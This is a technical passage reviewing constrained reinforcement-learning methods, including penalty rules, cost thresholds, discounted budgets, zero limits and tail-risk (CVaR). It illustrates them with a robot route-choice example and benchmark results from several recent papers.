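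The study's soft rule is an exponential of the excess and changes the probabilities of actions instead of their reward, so the study is evidence about graded and hard penalties in general, not a direct test of ratios. The exponential is also much harsher than the capped ratio. With costs in the robot's units, C's weight would be 0.37, compared with 0.91 under the capped ratio, and D's would be about two billionths.

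The hard rule is less strict than it sounds, because the program multiplies the remaining budget by 1.25 or 1.5, depending on the environment, before comparing. With a multiplier of 1.25 and exact critics, a limit of 10 becomes 12.5 and route C passes. Taking the highest of four estimates presumably offsets some of this leniency.

The five benchmarks came from the environments used to test SCARED: the SafeDarkRoom grid, its version for simulated robots (Point and Car), and running at new target speeds (Ant and HalfCheetah). Each test covered 100 tasks. The table shows how the soft rule changed total return and mean cost relative to SCARED alone, averaged over a range of budgets. For decisions made before the budget ran out, the last two columns show how often the agent took an over-budget action and how often none of its eight candidates was within budget.

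| Benchmark | Return | Cost | Took an over-budget action | No candidate within budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDarkRoom | +54.4% | −44.1% | 0.9% | – |
| Point | +36.3% | −2.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Car | +10.1% | −1.0% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Ant | +31.0% | −74.2% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| HalfCheetah | −39.1% | −81.3% | 22.5% | 20.7% |

The soft rule raised return and lowered cost on four benchmarks, and exceeded the cost budget mainly when that budget was close to zero. On Point and Car, its cost was higher than SCARED's in the first one or two episodes, before the agent had much experience of the task. On HalfCheetah, the agent became very cautious.

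The hard rule gave similar results on most benchmarks, though on SafeDarkRoom it slightly lowered both cost and return. The last two columns almost match in the four robot environments, which suggests that the soft rule took over-budget actions almost only when it had no alternative. The soft rule was therefore already close to a hard filter there, which may explain why the results differed so little.

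HalfCheetah was the exception. Switching to the hard rule there raised both return and cost. With accurate predictions, discarding over-budget actions should lower cost. Kwon and colleagues point to the model trained alongside the critics, which predicts how the agent's internal summary of the situation will change. The model's error on HalfCheetah was about five times as large as on any other benchmark. Small errors can move a candidate across the threshold, as with the misjudged costs of B and C. This explanation fits the data, but they didn't test it separately. Sampling more candidates didn't help. Even with 16, about a fifth of decisions had none within budget.

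Their theory gives no reason to prefer the hard rule either. They prove that if the lowest-cost candidate at the start of an episode is within budget, the final overrun is at most the sum over all steps of three terms: the critic's error, the model's prediction error, and the gap between the predicted cost of the chosen action and that of the lowest-cost candidate. The hard rule can also leave such a gap, because it chooses among all candidates that pass.

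The earlier SafeDarkRoom comparison of penalising only the excess with penalising all predicted cost also included larger values of β, the factor in the exponent. The table shows return, with cost in brackets.

| β | Penalty on the excess | Penalty on all cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.780 (1.816) | 0.647 (2.043) |
| 1 | 0.769 (1.750) | 0.633 (1.833) |
| 2 | 0.593 (1.489) | 0.590 (1.633) |
| 5 | 0.382 (1.057) | 0.434 (1.379) |
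| 10 | 0.218 (0.948) | 0.128 (0.859) |

Neither penalty gave both higher reward and lower cost at every β. But when reward is plotted against cost, every result for the penalty on excess cost lies above a line through the results for the penalty on all cost, so penalising only the excess earned more reward at the same cost. This supports the capped ratio over the plain one, since the cap also leaves permitted cost unpenalised.

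Like p, β controls how close the penalty is to a hard rule. As β grows, the weight on over-budget candidates falls to zero if any candidate is within budget. If none is, the weight shifts to the candidate with the lowest cost. At β = 10, return had fallen to 0.218, although the hard rule did the full agent little harm on the same benchmark. The cause was probably poor cost estimates, because the agents in the β experiment trained without the model that predicts the next internal summary. In a separate test at the usual setting, removing that model raised cost from 0.920 to 1.747 and lowered return from 0.898 to 0.770. Using one critic instead of four raised cost to 1.240.

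Predictions also became outdated in long tests. The Point agent had trained on records of about 20 episodes. Between the 20th and 100th test episodes, its cost rose from 1.7 to 11.5 and its return fell from 0.64 to 0.34, with the soft rule active throughout.

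## How the cost threshold trades reward against cost

The robot's cost limit has been 10 so far, but someone has to choose this limit, and a different one would change the robot's behaviour and its reward. Let R*(d) be the highest expected reward of any policy whose expected cost is at most d.

### The reward that each limit allows

No policy meets a limit below 2, because route A has the lowest cost, which is 2. At d = 2 the robot always takes A and earns 20. As the limit rises, the robot can take C more often, and each extra unit of cost adds 55/9, or about 6.1, to its reward. From d = 11 it mixes in D, which adds only 45/19, or about 2.4, per unit of cost. Above d = 30 the limit has no effect.

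| Limit d | Best reward with mixing | Gain from a slightly higher limit, per unit | Best single route | Choice under the capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38.3 | 6.1 | A (20) | C |
| 9 | 62.8 | 6.1 | B (60) | C |
| 10 | 68.9 | 6.1 | B (60) | C |
| 11 | 75 | 2.4 | C (75) | C |
| 12 | 77.4 | 2.4 | C (75) | C |
| 20 | 96.3 | 2.4 | C (75) | D |
| 30 | 120 | 0 | D (120) | D |

The slope of this curve is the optimal multiplier. Under strong duality, every policy satisfies J_r ≤ R*(d) + λ*(J_c − d), the inequality that makes the hinge exact. The best policy for some other limit d′ costs at most d′, so

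R*(d′) ≤ R*(d) + λ*(d′ − d)

The right-hand side is a line with slope λ* that meets the curve at d and never falls below it. If the curve is smooth at d, its slope there must therefore be λ*. At a corner, a range of multipliers is optimal, such as 2.4 to 6.1 at d = 11.

The final multiplier is therefore useful to whoever set the limit. If λ settles near 6.1 at d = 10, allowing the last unit of cost increased the reward by about 6.1 units. If that gain doesn't justify a unit of exposure to the robot, the limit is too high.

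If the robot must stick to one route, no such exchange rate between reward and the cost limit d exists, because the best reward rises only in jumps. It goes from 20 to 60 at d = 9, to 75 at d = 11 and to 120 at d = 30. Raising the limit from 9 to 10.9 adds no reward, but a further increase to 11 adds 15.

With exact critics, the indicator penalty reproduces these jumps. A hinge on each action does so only if its weight is large enough. For a limit d from 9 to just below 11, the weight must exceed 15/(11 − d), which is 7.5 at d = 9 and 150 at d = 10.9. The capped ratio instead picks A up to a limit of about 2.9, C from there to 18.75, and D above that. Tightening the limit from 18 to 3 therefore changes nothing, and the robot still takes C, which has a cost of 11.

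### The number to compare with Q_c

A limit on the plain total cost per episode has to be converted with the discounting formula given earlier before it can be compared with Q_c. At γ = 0.99, a limit of 25 over 1,000 steps, or 0.025 per step, becomes about 2.5. An agent that compares Q_c with 25 would allow about ten times the intended cost. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) instead states its limits as an average cost per step, so they don't depend on episode length. For long episodes, dividing a per-step limit by 1 − γ gives the discounted limit, which in the example above is 0.025/0.01 = 2.5.

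The conversion works only if cost builds up evenly. If the agent incurs all 25 units in the first 25 steps, the discounted total is 22.2, and the agent appears to be far over a limit that it has exactly met. A cost of 1 on each of the last 200 steps adds up to eight times the limit, but the discounted total from the start of the episode is only 0.03. Checking Q_c at later states would reveal the problem, since Q_c is about 87 when those 200 steps begin, but by then the agent may be unable to avoid the cost.

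### The budget that is left

Q_c covers only future cost. Suppose the robot has already spent 8 of its 10 units and now considers an action with Q_c = 9. The action passes a fixed check against 10, but the robot can expect to end the episode at 17. The check should compare Q_c with the remaining budget, which is 2. With discounting, a cost at step t counts γ^t times as much as one at the start, so the right comparison is

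Q_c ≤ (d − discounted cost so far) / γ^t

The remaining cost budget matters when each episode should stay within the limit. If the limit applies only to the mean over many episodes, low-cost episodes can make up for a high-cost one, and some optimal policy of a discounted CMDP ignores past cost.

As in SCPO, the policy also needs the cost so far as an input, because a robot that reaches the junction with 10 units of its cost budget left should take B, and one with 5 left should take A. The cost critic needs the same input, because future cost depends on the policy's later actions, which depend on the cost so far.

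*Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2024) adds the cost so far to the agent's state and uses it to decide when to apply a penalty. The reward stays the same while this total is within the limit. On the step that takes the total over the limit, the method subtracts λ times the total so far, and on each later step it subtracts λ times that step's cost. It divides every penalty by γ^t to cancel the discounting, so an episode with total cost D keeps its full reward if D is within the limit and loses λD otherwise.

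This penalty combines features of the indicator and the linear penalty. With d = 10, A and B keep their scores of 20 and 60, while C scores 75 − 11λ and D scores 120 − 30λ. B is best for any λ above 2. The hinge on each action needed a weight of 15 because it penalised C for only one unit of excess. Here even a tiny excess brings a penalty of about 10λ, so the required weight doesn't grow without bound as the excess shrinks. Subtracting 130 from every route's reward leaves the choice unchanged because the penalty is subtracted rather than multiplied, whereas under the indicator the choice switched to the unsafe routes.

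Jiang and colleagues prove that the resulting policy meets the limit on mean cost if λ is at least

(best reward with no limit − best reward if no episode may exceed d) / (d − highest mean cost from episodes within d)

For the robot, this is (120 − 60)/(10 − 9) = 60, thirty times the weight needed. If one of the permitted routes had a cost of exactly 10, the denominator would be zero and the theorem would give no usable weight.

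In an example from Jiang and colleagues, two routes earn 8 at a cost of 5 and a third earns 3 at a cost of 3. The cost limit is 4, and the agent must take each route at least a tenth of the time. A linear penalty favours the lower-cost route once λ reaches about 2.5, while their penalty does so once λ reaches 1. Under either penalty, the agent then earns 4 on average at a mean cost of 3.4 (the paper gives 3.8). If the limit applies only to the mean cost, however, the agent could take the lower-cost route half the time and earn 5.5 on average. Needing a lower λ is a modest advantage, since a higher λ does no harm in itself, though Jiang and colleagues argue that a lower value helps the agent reach safe behaviour sooner.

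Their actor-critic version, Safe SAC, also filters actions. It allows an action only if

Q_c + cost so far − cost of the current step ≤ d

where Q_c is the larger of two critics' estimates. The subtraction is there because the first two terms both include the current step. On two navigation tasks with a limit of 15, Safe SAC earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within the limit. CPO earned about as much but exceeded it.

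### Changing the limit after training

Most agents learn for a single cost limit d and need retraining when it changes. *Dual Variable Actor-Critic for Adaptive Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Heo and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to avoid this. It gives the penalty weight λ to the policy and the critics as an extra input and draws a random λ for each training episode. The agent, DVAC, therefore learns behaviour ranging from risky at low λ to cautious at high λ.

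For a given limit, DVAC then searches for the λ whose predicted cost is d. A binary search works because expected cost can't rise as λ rises. Let λ′ be higher than λ, and let J_r, J_c and J_r′, J_c′ be the reward and cost of the best policies at the two prices. Each policy is best at its own price, so

J_r − λJ_c ≥ J_r′ − λJ_c′

J_r′ − λ′J_c′ ≥ J_r − λ′J_c

Adding the two lines gives (λ′ − λ)(J_c − J_c′) ≥ 0, so J_c is at least as large as J_c′.

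On the four routes, the search for a cost of 10 would converge to λ = 6.1, where the cost jumps from 11 to 2. DVAC's objective includes a bonus for random behaviour, which should smooth such jumps. In four simulated navigation tasks, the λ DVAC found gave a mean cost between 63% and 100% of the threshold.

The search can also respond to new surroundings. Lee and colleagues trained an agent among eight hazards and tested it with four and with twelve. They estimated cost either from stored training states or from the states the agent had just visited.

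| Source of states | Reward, 4 hazards | Cost, 4 hazards | Reward, 12 hazards | Cost, 12 hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 24.2 | 12.4 | 13.4 | 36.6 |
| Recent | 25.8 | 17.2 | 11.1 | 33.2 |

With recent states, the agent took more risk in the sparse setting, where reward rose 7% and cost rose 39%, and less risk in the crowded one, where cost fell 9% and reward fell 17%. Neither trade was especially good. On a real wheeled robot, DVAC had a cost of 3.7, compared with 17.6 to 27.6 for three other methods with similar reward. Its main drawback is that it keeps running unsafe policies in the environment until training ends, because it uses random values of λ.

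An offline agent doesn't have that problem, because it never acts during training. QPT, which Hu and colleagues published in September 2026, takes the limit itself as an input. Its Transformer reads the last ten steps along with two targets, the reward still to earn and the cost still to spend. Training minimises

imitation error − η₁ × mean Q_r / mean |Q_r| + η₂ × mean Q_c / mean |Q_c|

The numerators use the actions the policy proposes, and the denominators use the recorded ones. Training treats the denominators as constants, so the policy can't lower its loss by changing them. The weights η₁ and η₂ set the balance between reward and cost.

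The limit d appears nowhere in the two critic terms. They amount to a linear penalty at a fixed price, so they push the policy towards lower cost even when the budget is ample. On HopperVelocity, Hu and colleagues added the terms one at a time, with the filter off:

| Training objective | Reward | Cost (limit 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| With the reward term | 0.85 | 0.99 |
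| With the cost term | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| With both | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The limit enters in two other places. One is the cost target, which the Transformer learns to match because each recorded trajectory is labelled with its true total reward and cost. Some requests are impossible, such as a reward of 100 within a cost of 10 at the robot's junction. For these, QPT copies the best recorded trajectory that meets the cost target and relabels the copies with the impossible request. The robot would learn to choose B for that request, putting the cost target ahead of the reward target.

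The other is the filter described earlier, which discards candidate actions whose Q_c exceeds the remaining budget. QPT gives the filter 50 candidates at each step, all with the same cost target. After each step, QPT subtracts the reward just received from the reward target and the cost just incurred from the cost target. The remaining budget is therefore an input to the policy as well as the filter's limit.

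As published, the filter compares a discounted Q_c with an undiscounted total. With γ = 0.99 and 1,000 steps, an agent steadily accumulating a total cost of exactly 10 would have a Q_c of about 1 at the start, so the filter would seldom reject anything until late in the episode. Most of the control over cost may therefore come from the cost target and the cost term in training.

Hu and colleagues tested QPT on all 38 DSRL tasks with a cost limit of 10, scaled to 1. The table compares QPT with CDT, which uses the same kind of Transformer without critics, and BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe trajectories. Each entry gives the average reward, with cost in brackets.

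| Suite | QPT | CDT | BC-Safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (21 tasks) | 0.42 (0.69) | 0.51 (2.73) | 0.36 (0.74) |
| Bullet Safety Gym (8) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.61 (0.95) | 0.58 (0.44) |
| MetaDrive (9) | 0.71 (0.84) | 0.42 (0.57) | 0.36 (0.13) |

QPT was the only one of nine methods to stay within the limit on every task, and on 29 tasks no other method within the limit earned more. The exceptions include three of the four Button tasks, where QPT's reward was below the lowest return on record. However, Hu and colleagues used test results to choose each method's settings, picking those that earned the highest reward while staying within the limit. Somebody with only a fixed dataset couldn't choose settings this way, and doing so may help explain why so many of QPT's costs are just under 1.

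The experimenters then changed the limit without retraining and compared QPT with CDT on five tasks. Both agents got more reward as the limit rose. On the three tasks where both stayed within the limit, QPT got more reward at lower cost. On CarButton1 and PointButton1, CDT got more reward but exceeded the limit, while QPT stayed within it. This is good evidence that one trained policy can work under several limits, though not fully automatically, because the experimenters also adjusted the reward target for each limit. SCARED's agents, which learn online, similarly take the cost budget as an input.

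### A limit of zero

Several of these difficulties disappear if the limit is zero. Since cost is never negative, a mean of zero requires zero cost in practically every episode. Discounting doesn't matter, and the remaining budget is always zero.

Kanwar, Wagner and Ong (2026), in *SB-TRPO*, argue that the limit should be zero whenever a cost stands for a catastrophe. They say a positive limit suits battery use or wear, but any collision with a person is unacceptable. In their view, a threshold such as Safety Gymnasium's 25 confuses the problem statement with an algorithm setting.

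The usual penalties work badly when the cost limit is zero. Cost can't fall below that limit, so a Lagrange multiplier never decreases, and one that has grown too large leaves the agent permanently overcautious. The usual guarantee of strong duality also no longer applies, because it requires a policy with cost strictly below the limit.

When the threshold d is zero, the ratio and indicator penalties are equivalent. The ratio penalty's capped weight, min(1, d/Q_c), is then zero for any positive Q_c, so it cancels all reward. Both penalties therefore depend on the critic predicting exactly zero cost for safe actions. If the critic predicts 0.001 instead, those actions lose all their reward too. SMPO's weight is undefined at d = 0 because it divides by b^d − 1, which is zero. In practice, these penalties need a small positive threshold.

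SB-TRPO uses no penalty. Each update mixes two small policy changes, one that raises reward as much as possible and one that lowers cost as much as possible. The second gets just enough weight to achieve a fraction β of the largest possible fall in cost. Suppose the cost-lowering change would lower cost by 4 and the reward-raising change would raise cost by 1. With β = 0.75, the mixture must lower cost by 3, so the cost-lowering change gets a weight μ such that 4μ − (1 − μ) = 3, or μ = 0.8. Setting β = 1 gives CPO, which tends to get stuck at a safe but useless policy.

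Kanwar and colleagues set the cost limit to zero for every method and trained five seeds on eight tasks. They report the share of episodes with no cost and a "safe reward", which counts the return of any episode with a cost as zero. The table shows safe reward, with the share of cost-free episodes in brackets.

| Task | PPO-Lag | CPO | SB-TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal2 | 1.3 (47%) | −1.3 (86%) | 1.6 (68%) |
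| PointButton2 | 0.58 (18%) | −2.4 (76%) | 0.9 (47%) |
| CarGoal2 | 1.2 (45%) | −0.73 (82%) | 1.4 (66%) |
| CarCircle2 | 7.5 (86%) | 0.96 (99%) | 7.5 (99%) |
| Hopper | 510 (58%) | 880 (100%) | 860 (100%) |

SB-TRPO balances reward and cost sensibly, but its cost is still far from zero on the harder tasks. Its mean cost was 18 on PointGoal2 and 15 on PointButton2, not far below the 25 that Kanwar and colleagues object to. "Safe reward" is also an indicator penalty, applied to whole episodes, and it has the same problem with negative values, because an agent with a negative return improves its score by having an accident.

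SB-TRPO still has a parameter to tune, β. When Kanwar and colleagues raised it from 0.6 to 0.9, safety rose and reward fell along an almost straight line, so β controls the trade-off much as a threshold or a multiplier does in other methods. SB-TRPO uses no critics and estimates reward and cost directly from recorded episodes. Adding critics on PointButton2 raised reward from 1.9 to 5.0 but also raised cost from 15 to 36. Kanwar and colleagues attribute this to the rarity of costs, which gives the cost critic much less to learn from than the reward critic.

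### Rare, large costs

At any positive limit, a policy's mean cost can be acceptable even though some outcomes cost far more than the limit. In one version of route B, the mean cost of 9 came from one trip in ten that cost 90. A common measure of these worst outcomes is conditional value at risk (CVaR). At the 95% level, CVaR is the mean of the worst 5% of outcomes, which is 90 for that version of route B.

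Hou and colleagues measured mean cost and conditional value at risk (CVaR) on five simulated tasks, using an artificial cost with occasional spikes. Of 175 trained policies, 18 had a mean cost within the limit but a CVaR above it. The table shows results for two methods on four of the tasks, with all costs given per step.

| Task | Limit | PPO-Lag: reward | Mean cost | CVaR | BCPPO: reward | Mean cost | CVaR |
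|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push1 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.435 | 1.332 | 0.72 | 0.098 | 0.198 |
| Goal1 | 0.65 | 18.75 | 1.461 | 2.013 | 17.37 | 0.123 | 0.173 |
| Hopper | 0.016 | 3,498 | 0.089 | 0.099 | 773 | 0.012 | 0.013 |
| Ant | 3.4 | 3,943 | 0.480 | 0.540 | 1,287 | 0.117 | 0.159 |

On Push1, PPO-Lag's mean cost was a third below the limit, but its CVaR was twice the limit. These figures are rough because each policy was tested on only 20 episodes, so CVaR is the cost of the single worst episode.

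BCPPO, their own method, trains five cost critics and adds a small penalty wherever they disagree. The penalty's size comes from an option-pricing formula that reduces to a constant times the standard deviation of the five predictions. With their settings the constant is about 0.002, whereas Wu and colleagues' cautious cost estimate might add one or two standard deviations. The penalty applies only while the ordinary multiplier is above zero.

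The charge therefore probably doesn't explain BCPPO's low tail costs. On Ant, the multiplier was positive in only 0.1% of the logged updates, and two other methods from the same code had similarly low rewards and tail costs. Removing the charge had mixed effects across three tasks. Hou and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and they don't present the charge as a safety guarantee. Their results are stronger evidence that there is a gap between mean and tail costs than that the charge closes it. Somebody who cares about single episodes would do better to limit the tail directly or penalise each episode, as Jiang and colleagues do.

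### Where the number comes from

Ganai and colleagues object that choosing a cost threshold takes tuning or prior familiarity with the environment, and the experiments support this. Hou and colleagues reused a limit of 0.65 from an earlier protocol for their navigation tasks and set Hopper's limit at 0.85 times the cost of one short preliminary run. Ant's limit of 3.4 was so loose that six of the seven methods had mean costs below 0.7. Yang and colleagues set their limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. Such limits are convenient for comparing algorithms, but they aren't based on a judgement about how much harm is acceptable.

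Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning (RCRL), which Ganai and colleagues survey, removes the threshold. It divides states into feasible ones, from which some policy can avoid every future violation, and infeasible ones. In feasible states the agent maximises reward while staying feasible, and in infeasible states it minimises the worst future violation. The method learns a separate multiplier for each state. In infeasible states the multiplier grows without bound until reward has a negligible effect on the objective, so the method doesn't need the set of feasible states in advance.

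RCRL assumes that nothing is left to chance. RESPO, a later method, instead estimates φ, the lowest achievable probability of entering a violation, and maximises

(1 − φ) × reward value − φ × cost value

subject to zero expected cost, a constraint that it weights by 1 − φ. This scales reward by the chance of staying safe, much as SCPO does.

These methods fix the cost threshold at zero, so the user doesn't have to choose one. Every route from the robot's junction has some cost, so φ is 1, reward no longer affects the choice, and RESPO would take A. That is right if the cost counts collisions, but wrong if it counts minutes near people and the warehouse can accept ten such minutes.

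A designer can also postpone choosing the limit until its consequences are visible. With an agent like DVAC or QPT, the designer can try several limits on one trained policy and plot the reward at each. For the robot, the plot would show that each extra unit of cost adds about 6.1 units of reward between costs of 2 and 11, and 2.4 between 11 and 30. The designer must still judge how much a unit of cost matters, but can do so without first knowing the environment well.
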